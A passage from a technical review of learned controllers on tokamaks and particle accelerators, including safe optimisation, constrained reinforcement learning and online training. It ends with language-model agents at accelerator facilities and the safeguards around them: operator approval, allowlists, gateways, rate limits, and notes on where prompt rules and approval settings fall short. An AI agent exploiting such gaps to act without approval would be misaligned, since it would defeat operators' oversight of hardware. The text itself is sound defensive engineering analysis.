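| Profile model with a planning algorithm | Shape the density and rotation profiles | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 ms |

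PACMAN computes faster than the actuators respond. The beams take about 10 milliseconds to produce a well-averaged change in power, and a mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to re-aim. PACMAN would still be too slow to respond to a loss of vertical control, which can lead to a disruption in less than a millisecond.

How much authority the learned component has varies widely. The RL policy sets the heating requests directly, within the clamps. One network classifies the plasma state and selects one of three others to set the power. The wave detector only estimates how strong the waves are. A simple formula multiplies the gap between this estimate and its target by a user-chosen gain, and further limits restrict the beam power and how quickly it may change.

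The profile controller predicts how the plasma will respond to different commands and searches for the best one within the actuators' limits. This avoids the problem in the 2024 experiment, where the policy kept commanding a lower power than the machine would deliver.

### A predictor with two choices

The learned model in the tearing-mode controller can do especially little harm. Directing microwaves from gyrotrons at the surface where the mode forms can drive a current that prevents it. On this surface, a magnetic field line goes around the ring twice for every turn around the ring's cross-section. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues point out in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that gyrotrons always aimed there can't be used for anything else. Their controller normally uses the gyrotrons to drive a broad current elsewhere in the plasma, which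 improves performance, and re-aims them at this surface only when the predicted risk is high.

DIII-D has six gyrotrons, according to Nuclear News. When the estimated risk rises above 10%, one switches to the vulnerable surface. A second switches above 20%, and others can follow at higher levels. A filter smooths the estimate so that one bad reading doesn't move a mirror.

The neural network only estimates the probability of a tearing mode. A human-written rule then uses that estimate to choose between two targets for each gyrotron. A false alarm therefore reduces performance somewhat, and a missed warning leaves the gyrotrons operating as usual. The 2024 policy could choose any permitted combination of beam power and plasma shape, so it had more ways to improve or worsen the outcome.

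In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained the predictor on 6,050 past shots, 1,476 of which had tearing modes. Given one unstable and one stable example, it assigned the higher risk to the unstable one about 85% of the time. When it correctly predicted a mode, it usually did so more than 500 milliseconds ahead, while the controller needed about 200 milliseconds to change the plasma.

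The experiment consisted of 11 shots. In the first three, the predictor gave correct warnings, but the gyrotrons did not respond. In two other shots, extra microwave power kept the plasma stable, and the predictor correctly indicated low risk. In the last three, the conditions were again unstable, but the controller re-aimed the gyrotrons and no tearing mode appeared.

The predictor failed in two shots at a lower plasma current, so Farre-Kaga and colleagues report a success rate of 82%. In both shots, a different kind of instability triggered the tearing modes, and the predictor had no measurements that would reveal it. The 10% and 20% thresholds didn't help because they apply only to the risk that the model estimates.

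The 82% figure applies to the predictions, not to how often tearing modes were avoided. The main evidence for avoidance is that three shots without control had tearing modes and three comparable shots with control did not. If re-aiming the gyrotrons made no difference and three of the six plasmas were going to tear anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were all the ones without control. The result is promising, especially because physicists already knew the mechanism, but it doesn't establish how often the controller would fail.

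### Searching for better settings without crossing a limit

PACMAN applies its clamps after a controller has chosen a command. Other methods, such as safe Bayesian optimisation, account for the limits while choosing. It is used on accelerators, where a search for better magnet settings could otherwise trip the machine. It models beam quality and each quantity that must stay within a limit, and tries only settings for which even a pessimistic prediction is within the limits.

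Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested this at PSI. They expressed each constraint as

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\text{loss}_i(x)-\text{limit}_i}{\text{limit}_i}$$

where $x$ is a group of settings, so that $g_i$ is −1 with no loss and 0 at the limit. The program may try $x$ only if

$$\max_i\,\mathrm{UCB}_i(x)\le-\tau$$

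where $\mathrm{UCB}_i$ is the upper end of the range that the model predicts for $g_i$, and $\tau$ is a safety margin, usually 0.1. Suppose a monitor's limit is 100. If the model predicts a reading of 75, give or take 10, the pessimistic value is 85 and the program may try the setting. If the uncertainty is 20, the pessimistic value is 95, which is inside the 10% margin, so the program must learn more from nearby settings first. Some versions also restricted each step to 10% of the permitted range, because the accelerator's feedback systems struggle to follow large jumps.

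The team first tuned five magnets on PSI's high-intensity proton accelerator, using about a twentieth of the normal beam current. A common search method with no safety rule tripped an interlock at step 12, and Bayesian optimisation without the rule did so at step 19. The versions of Bayesian optimisation with the rule caused no trips and cut the losses about as far as CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that avoided a trip but crossed a warning level.

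The team then tuned 16 magnets at full current, with 224 signals that could each stop the beam. One safe version completed the tuning twice without a trip. Another, which adjusted one magnet at a time, tripped the machine after 110 steps, and CMA-ES tripped it after 50. This experiment used an earlier set-up with no safety margin, and it reduced the 224 signals to one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. That combined signal can jump when a different monitor becomes the closest, but the statistical model assumes smooth changes. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that these jumps made the predicted ranges wrong, although noise near a limit could also have caused the trip.

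Their recommended set-up, with the margin, therefore had its clean record only at low current, where losses were smaller and the limits further away. The safety guarantee also depends on the first setting being safe and on the losses varying about as smoothly as assumed in the model. Kirschner and colleagues say that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way that its assumptions do not cover. To help people notice a bad assumption, their program plotted the settings it classified as safe, and experts could make it more cautious if they disagreed.

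A looser method makes the search less likely to choose risky settings but still allows them. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023), a review, notes that this reduces violations but can't guarantee there will be none. Most violations happen early, when the program has few measurements to model the limits with. The trip at step 110 shows that the danger remains even with more measurements if the model is wrong.

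### Constraints on a policy

Constrained RL separates the limit from the reward. The designers define a cost $c$, such as beam loss, and a budget $d$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward that also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the machine and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. A common way to do this, according to Anzalone, is to give the cost a penalty weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it has some to spare, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

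The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs. A policy with a budget of 1 could meet it with no loss in nine runs and a loss of 10 in the tenth. A limit on the average suits the slow build-up of radioactivity in equipment, which depends on the total loss, but not a coil current that must never exceed its maximum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes constraints that hold on average, with a certain probability, or in every state. The policy also met its budget only in a simulator, so it may exceed that budget on the machine if the simulator is inaccurate.

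*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) presents a method for the stricter task of keeping a quantity within its limit at every step. The method uses the model's errors on test data to set a safety margin around new predictions. In a simulated tokamak, the controller had to follow targets for the plasma's pressure and current distribution while keeping the twist of the magnetic field near the edge within a safe limit. It never crossed the limit, and it followed the targets more closely than the other methods that stayed within it. The margin's reliability depends on the test data resembling the conditions in which the controller will run, which is hardest to ensure when physicists try a new kind of plasma.

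A control barrier function works as a filter between a policy and the machine. The designers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. In a simple form, the filter allows a command only if

$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha)\,h_t$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the policy's command would break this rule, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

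If a coil has the same 12.5 kA limit as on EAST and carries 12.0 kA, its distance to the limit, $h$, is 0.5 kA. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $h$ must be at least 0.4 kA at the next step, so the current may rise by no more than 0.1 kA. If the policy outputs a rise of 0.3 kA, the filter cuts it to 0.1 kA. The permitted rise shrinks as the current nears the limit, so the current can approach the limit without crossing it.

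This works only if the filter can accurately predict the effect of a command. Suppose the current rises by 0.1 kA more than predicted at every step, and the policy keeps commanding the largest increase the filter allows. The distance to the limit shrinks from 0.5 kA to 0.3, 0.14 and 0.01 kA, and the current crosses the limit on the fourth step. There must also be a command that satisfies the rule at every step. If keeping the plasma in place takes more coil current than the filter allows, the filter can still protect the coil, but control of the plasma can be lost.

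A clamp on the coil's voltage needs no such model, but it wouldn't protect the coil from this slow rise, because even a small voltage keeps raising the current in a superconducting coil for as long as it is applied. Anzalone finds that particle physicists have so far relied mainly on penalties and on limiting the size of each action, and lists formal constraints among the main open problems.

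## Learning on a live accelerator

A team can train a policy on the accelerator itself instead of in a simulator. Its training then includes the offsets, drifts and faults that simulators leave out. But the policy can learn which settings are bad only by trying some of them on a real beam, and every update changes it slightly from the version people tested.

### What an approval covers

After a reviewer tests a policy and allows it to control a set of magnets, how the team runs the policy determines how far that approval still applies days later.

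A reviewer's test of a frozen policy can go out of date if the accelerator changes afterwards. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists causes of such changes, including depleted ion sources, ageing RF amplifiers and temperature shifts, some of which no instrument measures directly.

With periodic retraining, engineers update the policy using recent data and deploy the new version at a known time. The reviewer can and should repeat Monday's tests on each version, because a neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a policy retrained on warm afternoons might get worse at cold mornings. Rajput and colleagues reserve the term "continual learning" for methods that include some way to retain old knowledge.

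A policy that learns online changes while it operates, so the reviewer may never have seen the version that is running. The reviewer can approve only the starting policy, the reward, the training procedure and the limits around the policy. Limits imposed from outside apply to every later version, but further training can erase limits that the policy has learned.

Someone also has to decide when to retrain the model. Monitoring the measurements for changes may trigger needless retraining, because readings can shift without making the model wrong. Many methods therefore track the model's errors instead. According to Rajput and colleagues, drift is why few learned models on accelerators have been deployed and even fewer have stayed in long-term use.

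### Early studies at Fermilab and CERN

Around 2021, researchers at Fermilab trained a policy to regulate the magnet power supplies of the Booster, one of the lab's accelerators. As Anzalone describes, the policy learned on a surrogate model and chose among a few fixed adjustments. The team put it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, where it took a few microseconds to choose each command. The power supplies needed a command only every few tens of milliseconds, so the chip was fast enough, but the team tested it on a bench and kept it out of the working control loop. An earlier study had reported two to four times better regulation than PID control, but only on the surrogate. The researchers in that study had trained the policy there because training on the working machine was risky.

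In 2020, a group at CERN tried to cut the number of trials needed by using algorithms that learn more from each one. *Microsecond-latency feedback at a particle accelerator by online reinforcement learning on hardware* (Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues, 2026) cites that work in warning that such algorithms are harder to set up. CERN also still uses simulators. *Autonomous Optimization of RF Triple Splitting in the CERN PS* (Wulff, 2026) describes a controller trained with simulated bunch profiles. It is used for splitting each bunch of protons into three, which gives the bunches the right spacing for the LHC.

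### Twelve days on Injector 2

PSI gave a team 12 days on its Injector 2 cyclotron in spring 2025, long enough to train several policies on the machine and leave some of them running overnight. *First Experimental Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Its lead authors work for Transmutex, which wants such a controller for its planned reactor, and a patent application covers part of the method. They therefore have an interest in reporting success, although they also describe the failures in some detail.

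Injector 2 accelerates protons to 72 MeV by sending them repeatedly through up to four RF resonators. With fewer resonators, each turn adds less energy, so the beam needs more turns. The turns are then closer together at the exit, where a magnet has to deflect the last one without also deflecting the one next to it. The team tested five configurations: 60 turns with all four resonators; 72, 73 and 74 turns with three; and 89 turns with two, as if the other two had failed.

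Each morning, operators set up the day's configuration and optimised it at 2 milliamperes. They then reduced the beam to 20 microamperes for training, which cut its power from 144 kilowatts to 1.4 kilowatts. The weaker beam would make less equipment radioactive if the policy went wrong, and it was also smaller, which left room for bolder changes. It was still strong enough to give reliable phase readings.

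The policy controlled 14 actuators: the main magnet current, the voltage of one resonator, and 12 trim coils that correct the field locally. Before training, the team scanned the main current and the resonator voltage by hand to find where interlocks would trip, and kept the policy within those limits.

The magnetic field normally took about 60 seconds to settle after a change in the main current. To speed this up, the program commanded twice the intended change for 7 seconds (for example, 0.10 amperes instead of 0.05) and then returned to the intended value. This cut the settling time to about 10 seconds, which became the length of one step.

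Besides beam loss and interlocks, the reward covered the beam's phase and the use of the trim coils:

$$R=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{10}\right)+\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta I_{\text{loss}}}{30}\right)\right]-\frac{\lambda}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}|I_j|-P$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the beam's phase at eight probes, with the probes near the exit counting most, and $\Delta I_{\text{loss}}$ is the rise in beam loss. The trim-coil currents are $I_j$, $\lambda$ sets how much they cost, and $P$ is the interlock penalty. An attempt succeeded if the reward rose above −0.08, which in practice meant phase errors of about one degree. The policy had up to 40 steps per attempt, and the team considered it converged once it solved every later attempt within 10 steps.

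The training algorithm, TD3, adds random noise to the policy's commands to discover better ones. It also trains two critics to estimate the score of each setting and uses the lower estimate. If one critic predicts −0.3 for an untried setting and the other predicts −0.6, training uses −0.6. This makes the policy less likely to pursue settings that look good only because one critic overestimated them.

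### A rollback, then a pause

The team added software interlocks inside PSI's protection system. The interlocks tripped if a phase reading was invalid or out of range, if a loss reading was invalid or above a threshold, or if the extracted current differed from its nominal value by more than 20%.

After a first trip, the program returned to the last settings that had worked, with a small random change so that it didn't keep running into the same problem. If a second trip followed within 15 seconds, the program stopped issuing commands until the extracted current had stayed within 20% of nominal for 40 seconds (Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues, 2025, *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology for Cyclotron Beam*).

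The program recorded the cause of each trip for later study, but nobody had to understand the cause before the program resumed. The rules that J-PARC adopted after its 2013 leak would not allow this. An automatic restart is easier to defend at 1.4 kilowatts, within a range the team has just mapped by hand, than at full power. A stable current also doesn't show that the equipment is undamaged, and neither did J-PARC's test pulse.

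### What the learning cost

The table gives the results for the five configurations. Percentages are interlocks per step.

| Turns | Active resonators | Policy at the start | Steps to convergence | Interlocks before convergence | Interlocks after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | Untrained | 535 (4.0 hours) | 18 (3.4%) | 3 in 425 steps (0.7%) |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on a surrogate | 291 (2.3 hours) | 12 (4.1%) | 0 in 169 steps |
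| 74 | 3 | Trained at 73 turns | 1,117 (5.8 hours) | 48 (4.3%) | 3 in 383 steps (0.8%) |
| 89 | 2 | Untrained, according to the text | 114 (0.9 hours) | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | Untrained | 217 (2.1 hours) | 3 (1.4%) | 1 |

At both 72 and 74 turns, the interlock rate fell about fivefold after convergence. The rates are approximate, because the counts may include trips from when the program reset the machine between attempts. Even the lower rate of 0.7% per step is high for routine operation, since at one step every 10 seconds it means an interlock about every 24 minutes. Convergence tested how quickly the policy reached its target, so a policy could pass while still tripping interlocks.

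Each step took at least ten seconds. At 72 turns, training took four hours for 535 steps, which would have taken an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Resets and recovery from interlocks presumably account for much of the difference.

The operators' four changes of turn number took 76 minutes of fine-tuning in total and caused 13 interlocks, or about 10 an hour. Before it converged, the policy caused fewer per hour, 4.5 at 72 turns and 8.3 at 74. But it caused more per configuration, averaging 16 before convergence, compared with about three for each of the operators' changes.

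In both comparisons, the operators and the policy worked under different conditions. The operators were moving the machine to a new configuration and optimising it at 2 milliamperes, a hundred times the beam current the policy used. The policy started from the operators' working set-up and tried random variations within a range that people had chosen. The operators' trips probably came from the facility interlocks, whereas the policy also faced software interlocks. A fair test would give both the same disturbed beam and the same limits, and count the trips each caused before restoring the beam.

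The operators prepared a configuration faster, in 9 to 47 minutes. The policy needed a further 52 minutes to almost six hours of training, so training is worthwhile only if the team uses the policy often afterwards.

### When a head start helped and when it hurt

Pretraining might reduce the number of mistakes on the real machine. The team tested this at 73 turns by training two policies under the same conditions, one from scratch and one pretrained on the surrogate model of Injector 2. The pretrained policy reached good, stable rewards within a few attempts, while the one trained from scratch fluctuated more and learned more slowly.

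The same comparison at 89 turns had the opposite result. The pretrained policy learned erratically and, according to the conference paper, didn't reach the −0.08 threshold consistently. The policy that started from scratch converged in 114 steps without an interlock. The results tables in both papers, including the revised version of the longer one, list this successful run as pretrained. But the detailed descriptions in both papers' text agree that the successful policy started from scratch, so the table entry is probably a mistake.

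Haj Tahar and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the surrogate and the machine. But the surrogate was built from an archive that included several months of operation with two resonators of the same type, so having data with the same equipment active was evidently not enough. The resonator voltages, magnet settings or range of recorded conditions may also have differed. A reviewer would need to compare the surrogate's predictions with fresh measurements in the new configuration before accepting a pretrained policy.

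The absence of interlocks at 89 turns is also surprising, because this was the most sensitive configuration and the operators had seven interlocks with it. The conference paper suggests that a narrower range of permitted actions may have helped the policy. If so, that limit partly explains why this training run had the fewest interlocks.

The policy for 74 turns started with what had been learned at 73, but it took longer to converge than any other and caused the most interlocks. There was no run from scratch at 74 turns, so nobody can tell whether reusing the earlier policy slowed learning or merely failed to help. Either way, the paper's conclusion that reusing earlier policies substantially reduced adaptation time has little support. Haj Tahar, Barchetti and colleagues (2026) describe the policies as "highly configuration-specific" in a later talk, *First Experimental Demonstration of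 Machine Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*. An approval for 73 turns should not extend even to 74 without new tests.

### Overnight with the policy frozen

After training at 74, 89 and 60 turns, the team froze the policy and left it in control overnight, for about 12 hours each time. The frozen policy no longer added random noise to its commands. A program occasionally disturbed the settings to test whether the policy would correct them, and it did. No interlock tripped on any of the three nights. This fits the idea that exploration caused most of the earlier trips, although three nights provide little evidence about rare faults.

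At 74 turns, however, beam losses rose gradually during the night. The next day, about 30 minutes of retraining brought them back to nearly zero. At 10 seconds a step, the retraining took at most 180 steps, far fewer than the original training.

The reward can put a rough upper bound on the rise. If phase errors and trim coils had cost nothing, a reward above −0.08 would have required

$$\frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta I_{\text{loss}}}{30}\right)<0.08,$$

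or a rise in loss of less than about 4.8. Assuming that the formula uses nanoamperes, as the reported results do, the loss stayed well below the warning level of 30 nanoamperes whenever the policy completed a correction. The rise was therefore probably harmless during one night, but neither the interlocks nor the success criterion would have alerted anyone to it. A plot of the losses over time did reveal it.

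The rise in losses with the policy at 74 turns may be due partly to a looser success threshold as well as to drift, because the result still met that threshold. On the other two nights, the team used a stricter threshold of −0.06, which allowed smaller losses, and the policy kept losses low. Running the 74-turn policy for another night with the stricter threshold would have helped to separate the two possible causes. Tightening a threshold changes when the policy acts without changing the network, so a reviewer could check it more easily than a retrained policy.

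### Raising the beam current

The team then used the 60-turn configuration with all four resonators to test whether a policy trained at 20 microamperes could handle higher beam currents. At each current, a program moved the settings at random, and the policy then tried to restore the beam.

| Beam current (microamperes) | Loss before correction (nanoamperes) | Loss after correction (nanoamperes) | Steps | Final reward |
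|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.041 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.046 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.049 |
| 300 | 95.0 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.060 |
| 500 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.062 |
| 800 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 5 | −0.069 |

The policy restored the beam every time, and losses ended at 0.3 nanoamperes or less. This is good evidence that what the policy had learned at low current still worked at 40 times that current.

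Above 300 microamperes, some of the random resets produced unsafe combinations of settings and tripped interlocks before the policy could act. Haj Tahar and colleagues leave these trips out of the policy's record, so the claim that no interlocks tripped covers only the policy's own actions. That is reasonable when judging the policy, but a trip caused by the test program still stops the beam. The team narrowed the range of settings, reduced the largest permitted step, and continued. The later results therefore describe a policy with tighter limits than the one that trained at 20 microamperes.

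The resets had been safe enough at low current, and nobody had changed them for the higher current. A higher-current beam is wider and more sensitive to small changes, so the same random move became more dangerous. A reviewer approving a policy for a higher current should therefore recheck the whole test procedure, including the parts that involve no learning.

The final reward also worsened with each increase in current. If it kept falling in a straight line, it would reach the −0.08 threshold at about 1.1 milliamperes, well short of the machine's usual 2 milliamperes. The real trend might be better or worse, because the team found that the beam's width grows differently with current above about 1 milliampere. The tests stopped just below that point, at 58 kilowatts of beam power.

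### KARA: learning in bursts of less than a millisecond

At KARA, the electron ring in Karlsruhe, Scomparin and colleagues limited the harm from bad actions by letting the policy act only in short bursts. Once a second, strong magnets knocked the beam sideways, making the electrons oscillate around their normal orbit. On every lap, the policy used the beam's last eight position readings to choose the strength of a small corrective kick. The team stopped it after 2,048 laps, or less than a millisecond, so that it would not have time to lose the beam. They also kept the current so low that losing the beam would do no damage.

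A chip beside the accelerator ran the policy with a delay of 2.8 microseconds. After each burst, a computer in the control room used the recorded data to update the policy and loaded the new version onto the chip. Because the policy did not change during a burst, someone could in principle have tested each version before it ran.

The untrained policy made the oscillation larger. After training, every version the team tried damped it faster than a conventional filter. However, the team had tuned the filter by hand and acknowledges that better tuning could make it perform similarly. The team regards the experiment as a proof of principle and expects the conventional filter to remain in use for this task.

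One hundred updates took 0.076 seconds of interaction with the beam, while generating the same amount of experience in simulation took 17.6 seconds. But moving data between the chip and the computer and waiting for the once-a-second kick brought the total training time on the machine to 260 seconds, compared with 137 in simulation. The main benefit of training on the machine was realism. For example, the simulation left out a stray magnetic field that shifted the beam, but a policy trained on the machine coped with it.

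The training algorithm, PPO, discourages large changes in any single update. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any below 0.8 with 0.8. If the old policy chose a successful action 10% of the time, the update gains nothing by raising that above 12%.

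This keeps training stable, but it gives a reviewer little assurance over many updates, because a policy can move far from the approved version in small steps. Four increases of 20% in a row double a probability, and the team made about a hundred updates.

The reward didn't reliably show when the policy had stopped changing, either. It levelled off after about 50 updates because noise in the readings hid further improvement, but a monitor elsewhere in the ring showed the damping still getting faster at around 100 updates. The same noise could also hide a decline, which is a good reason to judge a learning policy by a measurement that its reward does not use.

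The same approach had narrower success on a harder problem, an instability in which electrons interact with the radiation they emit. Scomparin's 2025 thesis, *Real-time reinforcement learning with online training for large-scale facilities*, reports that a learned policy behaved much like a conventional controller, which worked only in a specific range of beam currents. The range probably reflects the physics of the instability, so more training might not widen it.

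### A fixed starting point at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, had already used a learned model that kept changing during normal operation. The ALS's electron beam supplies X-rays to many experiments at once. Users adjust rows of magnets called insertion devices to get the X-rays they want, and each adjustment slightly changes the height of the beam for everyone else. The Advanced Light Source (2019) reported that a neural network could predict these changes and correct for them in advance, while retraining on new data during user runs.

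Hellert, Ford and colleagues replaced that version in autumn 2023 because it needed too much upkeep in daily use and each retraining took about 15 minutes (*Application of deep learning methods for beam size control during user operation*, 2024).

The new system uses ordinary prediction, with no reward. The beam height $\sigma$ follows

$$\sigma=\sigma_0(u)+k\,w$$

where $u$ stands for the insertion device settings, $w$ is the strength of a fixed pattern of currents in 32 corrector magnets, and $k$ is a constant that the team measures. The network predicts only how $\sigma_0$ will change when a user moves a device. If it predicts a rise of $\Delta\sigma_0$, a simple rule changes $w$ by $-\Delta\sigma_0/k$ to cancel it.

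The team trained a base model on 12 hours of data and estimated that it would need around 50 more to predict the height as accurately as the instruments could measure it. To collect the first 12 hours, a program moved the insertion devices much more than users normally do, and some of their amplifiers tripped and stayed stuck for hours before operators noticed. Extreme positions also revealed damaged insulation on one device's corrector coils, which caused further trips. The team added audible alarms because a stuck device would otherwise spoil the training data.

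To make up for the missing data, the system fine-tunes the network during operation on roughly the last 1,000 readings, which cover about two minutes. Each round starts from the base model and usually takes less than a second. At one update per second, the ALS would go through 86,400 versions in a day, too many for anyone to review. But because every version is one short round of training away from the same approved base model, small changes can't accumulate from one update to the next as they can with PPO. A faulty camera reading affects new versions only until it leaves the two-minute buffer. The network also loses anything useful it learned earlier in the day unless people add it to the base model.

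A separate set of rules lets the learned controller act only when certain conditions are met, including enough beam current, a working orbit feedback system and healthy corrector power supplies. Over two months the facility lost its beam 12 times. Each time, the rules disconnected the controller, and it reconnected automatically shortly before users got their beam back. During user runs, the beam height typically varied by 0.32 micrometres, or 0.75%, close to the measurement noise of 0.3 micrometres.

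Operators can override any or all of these conditions for special experiments. An override changes what the controller may do, just as a new version of the network does, so a record of versions is incomplete without the overrides.

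## Language-model agents in the control room

The learned controller at the ALS only steadies the beam, by adjusting magnet currents in one pattern. A language-model agent at the same facility takes instructions in ordinary language and uses general tools, such as an archive search and a program that runs Python code. It reads the result of each step before taking the next, and a task can last from seconds to hours.

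Engineers can list every kind of command that a narrow policy might issue. The policy on TCV, for example, could only set the voltages of 19 coils. The ALS has more than 230,000 control channels, the named entries through which programs read measurements and change settings. An agent that writes its own scripts could use many of these channels in any order, so engineers can limit the value sent to each one but can't test every sequence. But operators can read an agent's plan and code, and usually have time to.

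### One request at the Advanced Light Source

Developers built the ALS's agent, the Accelerator Assistant, with Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that began with a single typed request.

The user wanted to know whether the beam's height showed hysteresis when the insertion devices moved. The agent had to look up the smallest and largest gap between each device's magnets over the previous three days. It then had to write a script that moved each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, stopping at 30 points each way. At every point, the script would wait 5 seconds and measure the beam height five times in one second. The agent handled the request in five stages:

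1. Plan. A language model condensed the request into a short task description and selected the relevant tools. It then wrote a complete plan, including which steps needed the results of earlier ones, before calling any of the tools.
2. Look-up. A small model turned "last three days" into dates. Another searched a database of about 10,000 important channels for the ones that matched phrases such as "beam size", using only a fixed set of search commands.
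3. Code. The model described what each script should do, then the form of the expected results, and finally wrote the Python code. Osprey's documentation describes an automatic scan that detects code that would change hardware settings.
4. Approval. The ALS required an operator to approve all write access to the control system. Code that only read data could run without this approval.
5. Execution and record. The code ran in a container, a closed-off software environment with restricted access to the machine. The system kept the logs, the results and a notebook containing the code, so that others could check or repeat the work.

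The agent wrote and ran three scripts, which calculated the ranges, moved the devices and plotted the results. The beam height showed no significant hysteresis.

Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) explain in *Osprey* that the agent plans the full procedure first because an agent that chooses one step at a time can stray from its goal or build on an early mistake, and gives people few natural points to intervene. With a full plan, an operator can see where the procedure is going and edit or reject individual steps. But users of that version could change the approval settings during a session by typing a short command. A facility that relies on approval therefore has to control who may change those settings and record each change.

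### The hundredfold saving

According to Hellert and colleagues, the agent cut preparation time by two orders of magnitude, from several hours of scripting and debugging to a few minutes. The reduction was probably somewhat smaller, since going from four hours to four minutes, for example, is a sixtyfold cut. The measurement still took about an hour, so in that example the whole job would have shrunk from five hours to just over one. That is a useful saving for an experiment run too rarely for anyone to write permanent software for it.

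The claim rests on one task and an estimate of how long an expert would have needed. Hellert and colleagues did not report a timed comparison, the number of failed attempts, how often the code contained errors, or how long the operator spent checking it. They also did not compare the agent with an expert using an ordinary AI coding assistant, which might have saved much of the same time. They say the system strictly upheld the facility's safety constraints, but a request for a forbidden gap, or one that named a device ambiguously, would have tested the safeguards harder than the sensible request they used.

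### Osprey in 2026

In *Status of Osprey* (May 2026), Hellert, Martino and colleagues reported that they had replaced their own planning software with a general-purpose coding agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code. Commercial agents change within weeks, too fast for a small laboratory team to keep up. The facility keeps control of everything around the agent, including the operators' screens, the safety checks and the connections to the machine.

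In the new version, an automatic scan first blocks code with obviously risky patterns. An operator then approves, changes or rejects the proposed action. Finally, the software blocks any command that addresses a channel not on the facility's list or sets a value outside that channel's limits. This last check can catch an out-of-range value that an operator approved by mistake, but not a permitted value sent at the wrong time.

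Replacing the agent's language model, like retraining a policy, means that earlier experience no longer shows how well the agent plans. A facility can switch among models from more than ten providers by changing one setting, and a new model may interpret the same request differently. After each change, reviewers could rerun a standard set of requests, including some that the system should refuse.

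Osprey has spread through MOAT, the Multi-Office Accelerator Team, which seven US national laboratories formed in 2025. Seven accelerator facilities have Osprey according to the May paper, and eight according to ATAP News' *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*. At SLAC's X-ray laser, an agent used data from earlier runs to set up an optimiser, a task that can take operators up to 15 minutes by hand. The optimiser then substantially improved the laser's pulses, though the paper gives no figure. At Fermilab, an agent found within minutes that an explanation in an old logbook entry didn't fit the machine's present configuration, and experts confirmed this.

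The developers selected these successes and gave no count of failed attempts. Fermilab repeats the hundredfold claim for specific tasks but describes the team's AI systems as still in early development. In January 2026, 100 people attended a workshop on agents at large research facilities. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated accelerators' readiness as low and wanted evaluations that went beyond anecdotes.

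### A fallible operator

The most detailed advice on using these agents comes from the Advanced Photon Source (APS), an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (September 2026), Du, Yin and colleagues recommend treating an agent that controls instruments "as a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller".

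An agent's prompt, the written instructions given to the model, can easily include a safety rule, such as a ban on moving any motor beyond 20 millimetres. The model will usually comply, but it may misread the rule, apply it to the wrong motor or fail to see that a command breaks it, and nothing in the control system enforces the rule. A rule in a prompt is therefore closer to a learned limit than to an imposed one. Du and colleagues want equipment or ordinary code to enforce such limits by refusing any request outside them before it reaches the hardware.

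They consider the most robust place to separate reading from writing to be a gateway, a program between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway lets the agent read a named set of channels and change none of them. Engineers then allow writing only to the channels a particular job needs. Even if the agent writes a new script or opens its own connection, its commands must still pass through the gateway.

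An allowlist names the only tools, devices and procedures that the agent may use. Du and colleagues also prefer tools that carry out a whole tested procedure. To take an image, for example, the agent should give one tool a position and step size instead of moving motors and opening shutters itself. This makes the possible actions easier to list but gives up some of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive.

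A rate limit caps how often the agent may send commands. An agent stuck in a loop could repeat a small, harmless adjustment until the total change was large, and the limit gives people time to notice. Logs should record who made each request, which tool the agent called and with what values, what happened, and whether an operator intervened.

An agent's memory needs similar control because notes from one session can affect what it does in the next. Du and colleagues let an agent propose a new procedure or lesson, but experts must test and approve it before other sessions rely on it. Each version keeps a record of its evidence and can be rolled back. Du and colleagues also warn against counting a claim as independently confirmed when several agents repeat it from the same logbook entry. An agent also should not treat a remembered approval as permission to act again.

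The APS applies much of this advice to its own accelerator, where it also uses Osprey. Most of the agents' work there is read-only. One agent searched for the source of a 60-hertz motion in the beam and found that one magnet power supply had a much stronger signal than the others. Staff then scheduled that power supply for inspection. When agents do change settings, they mainly run existing measurement routines. Du and colleagues base their advice on experience with deployments like these and do not measure how much each safeguard reduces errors.

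### A tool server with no approval step

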